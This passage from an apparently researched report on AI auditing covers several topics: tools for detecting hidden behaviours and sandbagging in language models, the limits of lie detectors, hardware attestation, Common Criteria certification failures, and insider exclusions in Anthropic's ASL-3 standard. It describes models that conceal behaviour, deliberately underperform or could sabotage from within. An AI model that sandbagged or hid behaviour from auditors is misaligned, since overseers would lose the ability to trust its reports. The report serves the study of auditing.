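White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by almost four points on the models that concealed best. One tool, which pushed models towards honesty, often made them confess to faults they did not have, so the agent wasted effort on false leads. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) reports that an AI auditor given internal evidence cited it more often but tied its findings less firmly to the facts. The auditor could write a plausible report even when the researchers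 had shuffled the evidence so that it no longer matched the case.

AuditBench's scoring is generous because it allows ten guesses. Every model in it has a hidden behavior, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger auditor might do better. Stronger audited models might also be better at concealing their behavior.

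A newer technique, from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), attaches a small trained add-on to a model so that the model reports behaviours it has learned. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next-best method in the paper's comparison. The real lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool.

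Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on the two sandbagging models from the final game. It reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for other models that had hidden behaviours but did not sandbag. The signal is real but weak, and the add-on did not identify what either model was doing. Critics later showed that the technique could fail, though they assumed a different attacker than its developers did.

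Detectors can also fail when the adversary behaves in ways the auditor did not train them to detect. Goyal and colleagues scored their lie detectors by the chance that they would rank a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the score fell to about 0.5 for two of the four language models. More training data often slightly worsened performance on new kinds of lie, probably because the detectors became too specialised.

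The choice of auditor is another source of error. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compared automated audits across several pairs of auditor and target models and found that the measured rate of bad behaviour depended heavily on the pairing. Auditors running on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 reported very different rates of compliance with harmful requests for the same DeepSeek model. A company that could choose its automated auditor might therefore get a cleaner report without changing its model. Naming the auditing model in the report, or using several, would make such a choice easier to notice.

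### When nothing is hiding

Limited access hinders an audit less when the target does not resist. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, asked GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 small models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. Of these, 24 had one planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect ran the wrong way. Although the auditor could only send in patient data and read the predictions, it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 16 minutes.

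A script that Liu and Yang wrote for those three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra had no hints about the kinds of flaw, but it also reported many more problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predetermined test. Most of the failures described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that was not in the model.

This auditor had less access than the teams in the sandbagging game and did far better. The comparison is imperfect because the clinical model has only 25 inputs to search, whereas a user can type anything into a language model. Even so, black-box access can be enough to find mistakes in a simple system but almost useless for finding a loyalty that someone has carefully hidden.

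### From planted behaviours to real companies

Researchers planted every hidden behaviour in these studies, and most of the models were small compared with frontier systems. It's unclear which way this biases the results. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that narrow training of this kind leaves traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that develops more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform never has to reason in writing about doing so, which removes a clue auditors might otherwise use.

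The experiments also don't involve a real company, so the auditors have no staff to interview, no compute accounts to compare with the declared training runs, and no whistleblower. An AAL-3 auditor might learn of a secret loyalty from an internal message without testing the model. But a real company could also refuse access, delay answers or choose which model to hand over, and none of the auditing teams had to deal with that. The detection rates therefore apply to model testing rather than to whole audits, and are most relevant to AAL-1, where model testing is a large part of the work.

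Field evidence could narrow this gap, but few outside audits of AI companies exist, and nobody knows what was missed in audits that found no problems. With a company's consent, researchers could plant a known fault in its system and see whether the regular auditors find it. This would evaluate the auditors' interviews and document checks as well as their model tests.

### Proving which model the auditors tested

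A company might also give its auditors one model and its customers another. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), proposes a technical defence based on trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor, also called enclaves, that keep their memory encrypted and can prove which code they ran. AAL-4 relies on hardware of this kind. The protocol works as follows:

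1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test questions.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that the key belongs to a genuine enclave running that software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither sees the other's material.
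4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A second attestation ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
5. A customer who later uses the model also reaches it through an enclave, which refuses to run if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its result.

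If the hardware works as intended, customers know that their answers came from the model that obtained the published result. This rules out a secret swap or an accidental mix-up between versions. Attestation does not improve the test itself, because a sandbagging model would also sandbag inside the enclave and its misleading score would receive a valid attestation. The log would also not include a model that the company had never submitted.

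Schnabl and colleagues name their adversaries unusually clearly, including someone on the network who intercepts, alters or forges messages, and someone with physical or administrator-level control of the machine, who might copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or draw conclusions from signals that leak out as it runs. They exclude attacks that only shut the service down, and everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which for the prototype is Amazon Web Services. They acknowledge that a customer might still be able to reconstruct part of the model from its answers.

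Running the same audit on several makers' hardware can reduce the need to trust any one of them, because readers can choose which attestation to believe. But each extra system holds a copy of the confidential model and test, and a single insecure one could leak both.

The prototype ran three standard tests on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version using graphics processors with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost.

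Compression also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge, from 58.9% for the full model outside the enclave to 51.4% for the compressed model inside it. The protocol lets a developer offer customers the full model after an audit of the compressed one, with proof that one derives from the other. Customers would then have to assume that the two behave alike, and that assumption matters more for a rare dangerous behaviour than for an average score.

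Frontier models are far too large for this prototype. Large-scale training and use spread a model over many graphics processors. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that existing enclaves on such processors did not yet support work across multiple chips. Ansari judged that the technology still needed research before regulators could rely on it for AI.

### When the adversary owns the machine

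Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop an attacker who has physical access to the computer. They build on confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside enclaves, but Ansari notes that sophisticated physical attacks generally fall outside its scope. A RAND report that Ansari quotes describes the security features of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, as designed for cloud customers who share hardware, and says they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

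An audit can inherit this exclusion even if nobody writes it into the scope. The exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents a cloud server and mainly fears other customers or a curious administrator. It is much less reasonable for an AI developer that runs its own data centres, because the developer has the most to gain from a false attestation and also controls physical access to the hardware. A report that cites attested hardware should therefore state who had physical control of it.

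Researchers also keep finding weaknesses in enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks, including one on memory that was presented in May 2025, the most recent on their list. Their attestations record which version of the enclave software ran, so users can stop accepting a version after someone finds a flaw in it. Anyone relying on an older audit would need to check whether its hardware and software are still considered secure.

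Ansari argues against calling hardware simply "tamper-proof" and sorts adversaries into three tiers.

| Adversary | Most realistic attacks | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Mostly through software | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-resourced groups that are not states | Some physical attacks, with tools on general sale | Make cheating cost more than complying |
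| States with specialised chip laboratories | Taking individual chips apart, or compromising the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Unlike RAND's attacker classes, which treat the company as a victim, these tiers include companies that want to deceive a regulator. However, they sort adversaries by type, which puts a leading AI developer in the commercial tier even though it has more money and more chip engineers than most groups in the second tier. An auditor who assumed that such a company would attack only through software would probably underestimate it.

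Against states, Ansari aims to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but try to make sure that someone would notice. Taking chips apart one by one is slow even for a state, so an adversary could probably alter only a small share of the chips in a large data centre, and inspectors would have to find one of the altered chips.

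Suppose a company has altered 50 of its 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 200 at random. If the alteration is always visible on inspection, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one altered chip. That could deter a company that values its reputation. As in the AAL-2 sampling example, the chance falls to zero if the company controls what the inspectors see.

Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because a hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture could affect an entire production run. Random sampling would then be of little use, because every chip the inspectors opened would look the same. They could recognise the change only by comparing the chips with a design they already trusted.

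## What happened to products certified under graded schemes

Researchers planted the faults in most of those experiments, so they knew what there was to find. The Common Criteria provide evidence from commercial products instead. Laboratories have evaluated thousands of them under this standard since about 2000, and some later turned out to have serious flaws. The adversary in these cases attacks the product, and is usually an outsider but sometimes an ordinary user. The record contains few cases of vendors deceiving their evaluators, and a chip can't deliberately underperform in an evaluation, as an AI model might.

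### Windows 2000 at EAL4

A vendor that wants a certificate writes a security target, which lists the protections the vendor claims for the product and the conditions it assumes. The vendor can base the target on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. Evaluators then check the product against the security target at one of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

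Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002. It met EAL4 plus a requirement for fixing reported flaws systematically, according to the *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) from NIAP, the US government's certification body. The contractor SAIC evaluated it by running Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and adding its own tests where Microsoft's seemed inadequate.

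The evaluation used the Controlled Access Protection Profile of 1999, intended for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual breaches. The profile excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded adversaries, and said it did not fully address malicious developers or administrators. NIAP also assumed that every machine on the network was under the same management, but expected ordinary users to try to exceed their permissions. The evaluation therefore covered an office clerk trying to open a manager's files, but not an attack by a stranger on the internet.

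In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that Windows's EAL4 rating meant users should keep the computer off the internet, do without email, and install nothing from a developer they didn't fully trust. His first objection was to the requirements. He argued that a level is useless to buyers who don't know what the evaluators checked, because a program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be no good to someone who needs a black one.

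Shapiro also thought little of EAL4 itself, because in his account its evaluators reviewed design documents and inspected almost no code. But he saw no point in a more thorough evaluation, which would only have made buyers more confident that Windows met a weak set of requirements. He did not reject graded evaluation as such. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quoted him as saying that "the scheme itself is sound".

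*On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) defended the certificate. The profile and the security target were public, and as far as Jarvis knew, nobody had claimed that they were enough for a computer on the internet. Jarvis did not think the framework was at fault if buyers compared products by level alone. Jarvis also corrected Shapiro by pointing out that EAL4 does require evaluators to examine a sample of the code, though they choose how much.

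Jarvis was right about the code, but buyers may not read a profile just because it is published. Microsoft (2002) announced the certificate four days after the date on NIAP's report. The announcement mentioned EAL4 and "the broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system, but not the profile or its assumptions. In it, Microsoft also said that SAIC's laboratory had exhaustively tested the source code. Microsoft did name the profile in a separate white paper, *Overview*.

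Even readers who found the profile could be puzzled by it. Hughes (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, pointed out that the same document described its setting as having "a moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), in a reply with the same title, interpreted "moderate" as "low". He explained that the word dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet, and complained of "grade inflation" among people who worked with the Common Criteria. If a subscriber to that list needed help with the wording, few office managers would have understood it on their own.

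Most commercial Unix vendors were certifying against the same profile as Microsoft, according to *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Luman, 2002), so Microsoft had not picked an unusually easy one. Shapiro thought Microsoft's profile was the most complete then available for operating systems, though Jarvis pointed to a stricter one that Windows could not have met.

By 2002, connecting a computer to the internet was normal, so everyday use exposed computers to the excluded threat. There is less evidence of the consequences. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 rating*, construx (2002), a commenter on the news site LWN, counted two critical security bulletins and one important one from Microsoft in the first 12 days of December. The bulletins show that flaws kept appearing in Microsoft's products, but not that anyone used one to attack an evaluated system.

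The certifiers kept the profile. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) reported that later versions of Windows also reached EAL4 under it. The United States has since abandoned EALs, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of failed evaluations. American laboratories now test every product in a category against the same profile, so vendors can no longer advertise a high EAL based on weak requirements. But the evaluators of these products search for weaknesses only as an attacker with basic attack potential would, so capable attackers remain outside the scope.

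### ROCA: a flaw in certified chips

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported a flaw in a software library that the chip maker Infineon supplied for its security chips. The library took a shortcut when it generated keys for RSA, a common encryption method. This made the keys less random than they should have been, so an attacker could work out a private key from the public one. The team estimated that the flaw, known as ROCA, affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards and the security chips in laptops.

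sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists one affected Infineon product from 2014 at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis. Infineon's security chip for PCs had EAL4, so these were not low-level certificates. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the key-generation function, and nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification.

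In *sec-certs*, a large study of Common Criteria certificates, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability. They found another 119 that referred to one of the 16, typically because a vendor had built a product on a certified chip. Any of those products might have been vulnerable, so each needed checking.

Nemec and colleagues, outsiders with only black-box access, found the flaw that accredited laboratories had missed. They had neither the source code nor the compiled library, and worked from statistical patterns in large numbers of keys that the chips had produced, which the laboratories apparently had not studied in this way. Nemec and colleagues also noted that even for certification the library came only as compiled files, without source code, so more access might have helped the evaluators too.

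ROCA is better described as a flaw that the evaluators missed than as one outside their scope, and Patel treats it the same way. RSA itself remained sound, and the faulty function was part of a certified library. The scope is still open to argument, because the Common Criteria exclude the quality of cryptographic algorithms, and a defender of the certificates could call Infineon's shortcut an algorithm.

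Infineon developed a replacement with the researchers, its customers and the German certification body, and submitted it for certification. Finding the affected products took longer than it should have. In June 2017, an Austrian health-care provider sent EU governments a notice that named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues report that the Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election with online voting. According to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*, the government suspended 760,000 cards, although the prime minister knew of no resulting identity theft.

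### EUCLEAK: about 80 evaluations

Infineon's chips had a second flaw that went unnoticed even longer. In *EUCLEAK*, a set of slides from the security firm NinjaLab, Roche explains what led him to it. In 2021, NinjaLab had shown that signals leaking from a chip made by NXP could reveal the secret key in a Google security token. The NXP chips were already old, so Roche next examined Infineon's SLE 78, the chip family most common in such tokens, which Infineon advertised as suitable for certification up to EAL6+. He found a leak there too and published it in 2024. An attacker who exploits the leak can forge digital signatures without keeping the token.

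The affected chips and library had passed about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, according to the EUCLEAK paper, as quoted in a reader's comment on a blog post by Schneier (2024). Evaluators assessed PC security chips at AVA_VAN.4 and everything else at AVA_VAN.5. Certifiers had also approved just under 30 updates through maintenance, a lighter procedure for minor changes.

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. So either each evaluation's chance of finding it was well below 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. Both are plausible. Laboratories may have repeated much the same checks each time, or relied on earlier results for a library that everyone believed was sound. A customer who counted the 80 passes as 80 separate pieces of evidence would have been badly overconfident.

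BSI accepted some of the affected products again only after recertification with updated software, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. Unlike Windows 2000, these products had been certified against strong attackers. Side-channel attacks are a familiar threat to security chips, and developers chose Infineon's library partly for its protections against them, according to Nemec and colleagues.

### Excluded threats and missed ones

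In each of the three cases, either attackers did something that the evaluation did not cover, or the evaluation covered the threat but the evaluators failed to find the weakness.

| Case | Threat | Covered? | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | Determined attackers, including strangers on the internet | No | Stronger requirements, or a warning printed beside "EAL4" |
| ROCA | Working out private keys from public ones | Yes, unless one counts the shortcut as an algorithm | Statistical tests of the keys, and a list of every product using the library |
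| EUCLEAK | Reading secret keys from leaked signals | Yes | New test methods, and evaluators who did not rely on earlier passes |

Evaluating Windows for longer under the same profile would not have made it safe on the internet. For the Infineon chips, the statement of scope was accurate but the search for vulnerabilities had failed, so a clearer statement would not have helped their owners.

Withdrawing a certificate works for only one of the two kinds of failure. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) explains that under the European scheme, authorities suspend a certificate when they notice that a product no longer meets its requirements, and withdraw it if the vendor can't fix the problem quickly. This would apply to a chip with the ROCA flaw. An operating system that strangers break into over the internet could keep its certificate, because it would still meet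 its requirements, which never covered such attacks.

Janovsky and colleagues note that evaluators of a network camera assumed attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network, and so probably never tested that connection. Patel describes a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by inserting a paperclip through a small hole in the case. Nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. Evaluators can miss crude attacks as well as mathematically advanced ones like ROCA.

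When one certified product is built on another, evaluators can miss a threat that the first product's certificate excluded. Janovsky and colleagues describe an example called Minerva, another leak of secret keys. A certified software toolkit had both secure and fast versions of its functions, and its security target stated that the fast ones had no protection against certain side-channel attacks. A company then built a smartcard on the toolkit and apparently used the fast functions by mistake. The card's evaluators failed to notice that the exclusion now applied to it. The same could happen when one company builds a product on another company's audited AI model.

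Outsiders can't always tell which kind of failure occurred. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which someone had found a flaw after certification. Several updates dismissed the flaw as out of scope and left the reasons in a document that isn't public. Another update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified.

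### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues tested statistically whether higher levels bring better security on average, which a handful of cases can't show. They collected 1,631 current and 3,725 archived certificates, and wrote software to match the certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. The software linked 362 certificates to at least one vulnerability. A manual check of 100 certificates found that 89% of the product matches were correct.

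They then compared each product's levels with the number of flaws published while its certificate was valid, and with the average severity of those flaws. The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer or milder flaws, and a value of 0 would mean that there was no such tendency.

| What the level measures | Number of flaws | Average severity |
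|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| How much of the product the vendor keeps under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |

The number of flaws was almost uncorrelated with the EAL, and the −0.02 could easily be due to chance. The other correlations in that column are also tiny, though some are statistically significant because the sample is large. Products certified at higher levels tended to have less severe flaws. This correlation is stronger, at −0.28, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings.

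Janovsky and colleagues conclude that more rigorous requirements are associated with fewer and less severe flaws for most of the measures they examined. Their evidence is stronger for severity than for the number of flaws. But the lower severity may not be the result of evaluators removing dangerous flaws, since version control correlates with severity as strongly as vulnerability analysis does, and keeping good records doesn't find flaws by itself. Perhaps careful vendors both keep better records and write safer code, and would have done so without an evaluation.

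The count is imperfect because researchers search popular products harder than obscure ones, so a product with no published flaws may just have been searched less. The study also leaves out smartcards because the chip industry seldom reports flaws to the database. Smartcards often have the highest assurance levels, and both ROCA and EUCLEAK occurred in them.

Janovsky and colleagues counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts that the evaluators never examined. They think this matches what users expect a certificate to cover, but it is the main limitation for a question about exclusions. A near-zero correlation could mean that evaluators at higher levels are no better at finding flaws, or that they might be better but most of the flaws lay outside the scope. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and a company choosing between a deeper audit and a broader one would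 need to know which is right.

### How far the record applies to AI

Famous failures are a biased sample of certified products. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) counts 1,619 current and 3,226 archived products up to December 2021. The 16 certificates directly linked to ROCA would be about 0.3% of that total, and including the 119 that refer to them would keep the share below 3%. Known failures can also undercount actual ones, because a product with an undiscovered flaw looks the same as a secure one. Chips with the EUCLEAK flaw, for example, would have counted as successes for 14 years.

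A certificate also covers only one version of a product in one configuration. Patel points out that when a vendor releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version or keep a version with a known flaw. This is already a problem for routers. It would be worse for an AI system that changes every week, because the system would no longer match its certified configuration by the time the certificate was issued.

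One advantage of frequent change is that the developer of a hosted AI model can correct a fault for all its customers at once, whereas Estonia had to deal with cards it had issued to people. Correcting the hosted model does not help if someone has already copied the weights.

AI is also harder to specify. Evaluators can take the list of encryption methods a router claims to support and test each one. Patel notes that a machine-learning component has no such list, because it learned its behaviour from data, and that people discover its typical failures in use instead of specifying them in advance. This makes it harder to tell an excluded threat from a missed one, since that requires a clear statement of what the evaluators were looking for.

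One option Patel considers is to certify the process that produces each version and examine only a sample of versions, but no certification scheme has yet made this work.

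## How AI companies name and exclude attackers in their own security standards

AI companies write their own security standards, choose which attackers to leave out, and can change that choice whenever they like, whereas the vendor of a certified product has to go back to the certifier to change its security target. The best-documented example is the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic designed to prevent the theft of model weights. The thief may be an outsider, an employee or someone at a company that hosts the model.

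### Who is on the list

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security for models that cross certain capability thresholds. These include the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Under ASL-3, the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the policy specifies which attackers this covers.

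| Kind of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Private groups | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| States | Programmes that attack widely with known methods | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Insiders | Those with no access to systems that process model weights | Those who have such access or can request it, and anyone compromised by a state |

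Anthropic leaves out the strongest states and private groups because it expects testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. None of the four reasons in the nuclear case was of this kind. Anthropic's reasoning depends on the thief keeping the weights private. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from a model that helps beginners, but if it published the stolen weights, beginners could use the model without any safeguards.

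### A footnote and eight days

Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in its policy shortly before it released its first model under ASL-3. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic released the model, Claude Opus 4, eight days later. It had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protection, but could not rule it out.

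The wider exclusion is in a footnote to the words "internal employees" in the list of in-scope attackers. Without the footnote, ASL-3 would appear to cover all staff. The footnote puts the risks from both groups "out of scope for ASL-3" and defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. This definition depends on permissions rather than skill, so it includes a new employee with no hacking ability who can request temporary access, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department who can't.

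If an auditor's test had shown on 13 May that an engineer with access to the weights could copy them and sell them to a criminal gang, the auditor would have had to count this against ASL-3, but the same result on 14 May would not have counted.

Anthropic (2026) calls version 2.2 a "minor revision" in its log of policy changes. The policy's own changelog gives a reason for each threshold. For weapons, Anthropic sees the danger as coming from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thinks theft is less likely to lead to this than a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards. It adds that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" does not change the risk much. At the research threshold, Anthropic worries mainly about AI systems that sabotage the company from within, which generally does not involve stealing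 weights.

The first reason is based on how likely theft and jailbreaks are, but not on how long their effects last. Anthropic aims to strengthen its defences within days to weeks of finding a jailbreak, but nobody can recall stolen weights that have spread across the internet. Theft could therefore be much less likely than a jailbreak and still account for most of the expected harm.

### Protection without a promise

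Anthropic still has defences against some of the insiders it excludes. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review.

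The report describes limits on outgoing data as "preliminary". Anthropic expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed, so the limits did not yet provide that protection in May 2025. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of employees, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range anticipated in the policy. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements.

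Requiring a second person's approval would hinder a dishonest researcher as well as a criminal with a stolen password. But an auditor who checks only for compliance with ASL-3 doesn't have to consider whether the researcher could talk a colleague into approving the request, because the standard excludes the insiders best placed to defeat the control.

### Greenblatt's objections

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the change the day after Anthropic announced ASL-3. He welcomed the new protections but accused the company of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been out of compliance before the revision.

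Greenblatt also listed innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard temporarily with measures that were too costly to keep up. The timing justifies questions but doesn't show a violation, since a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time might well discover that its wording was too broad. Records of the controls in place on 13 May could settle the matter, but outsiders have not seen them. Anthropic published the change with a comparison of the old and new texts, and Greenblatt gave it credit for doing so.

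Greenblatt also complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many people the footnote excluded. Anthropic did not explain what "systems that process model weights" covered. If the phrase included every system that let staff work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, Greenblatt thought the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff.

Excluding insiders matters even if the staff are trustworthy, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Organised cybercrime is in scope, and Anthropic's report lists stolen passwords and compromised laptops among the attacks the company considered. Greenblatt doubted that the company could stop a gang using an employee's account if it couldn't stop an employee with the same access. The gang may be somewhat easier to stop, since it may not know whom to ask for approval or how to avoid looking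 suspicious. Still, excluding insiders weakens the evidence that the company can stop outsiders, unless someone tests the stolen-account case separately.

Greenblatt also noted that security-minded employees often judge a company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Once the standard excludes these employees, one who spots an easy way to steal the weights can no longer say the company has broken its policy.

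Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's reasoning is strongest at the research threshold, where AI would dramatically speed up AI progress. ASL-3 has to be sufficient for every model up to that threshold. A model just below it would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government, whatever the risk of sabotage from within. The changelog does not address this. Greenblatt had more sympathy for weak security at the weapons threshold, and thought other AI companies' security commitments were worse.

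### Is a data-centre worker an insider?

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy because of a threat from people it does not employ. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and it had just announced that Microsoft would host them too. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines and, Habryka argued, extract the weights without much difficulty. He did not, however, think the underlying choice was very reckless.

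Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where the company deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, instead wrote that the threat was "out of scope" because of the May revision. According to Habryka, Clinton then said by email that the revision addressed the concern.

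Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about the meaning of "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own staff or, at most, its contractors. Karnofsky cited a definition from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which he thought supported a broader reading in which people with authorised access have much in common whoever employs them. He later said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the footnote referred to systems instead. On that reading, most data-centre workers are back in scope. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details.

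| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | A data-centre technician with no authorised access to the weights | What Anthropic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to systems that process the weights | In scope | Espionage teams at its hosts could not take the weights, even with an executive's help |
| Anyone with access to those systems, whoever employs them | Out of scope if the technician can reach the machines | Nothing about this technician |
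| Anyone authorised to access the weights themselves | In scope | The technician could not take the weights, though a few authorised people at the hosts might |

The policy's text favours Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and the policy deals with hosts under a separate heading, "third-party environments". Anthropic also requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, which suggests that the partners' staff matter to the standard. But the footnote's literal test is access to systems, which supports the broader reading.

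Habryka estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Both were well informed, yet they disagreed about how many people the definition covered, and that number could make the exclusion minor or serious. Suppose, for illustration, that each excluded person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500.

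Karnofsky doubted that the host companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve of it. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. However, Anthropic had named corporate espionage as a threat without exempting companies that seemed unlikely to try it.

### Version 3 drops the list

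Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the footnote and the list of attackers. For models that could help beginners make chemical or biological weapons, the company now promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", but says the specifics may change. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, retains this promise. In it, Anthropic says it now uses ASLs only for its present protections, because fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for future ones.

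| From | What the policy says about insiders and ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Before 14 May 2025 | Explicitly excludes only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state |
| 14 May 2025 | Excludes all insiders compromised by a state, and all who have or can request access to systems that process model weights |
| 24 February 2026 | Promises to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, with no list of attackers |

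Readers of the July policy have to follow its link to the 2025 announcement of ASL-3 to find out whether an engineer with access to the weights is in scope. The report that accompanied the announcement excludes sophisticated insiders, but refers readers to version 2.2 of the policy for an explanation of the term. This makes the exclusion harder to find than it was in the footnote. It is also unclear whether the exclusion still applies, since a company can maintain its controls without saying which attackers they would stop.

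Version 3 does address insiders elsewhere. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use it to do much more catastrophic harm. It also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them on its own. Version 2.2 had required security against state-level thieves for models that dramatically accelerated AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy presented some of the new recommendations as unilateral commitments. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

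The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. It counts AI systems as insiders. This monitoring would help detect theft or sabotage, but in planning it the company isn't claiming that an insider would fail at either.

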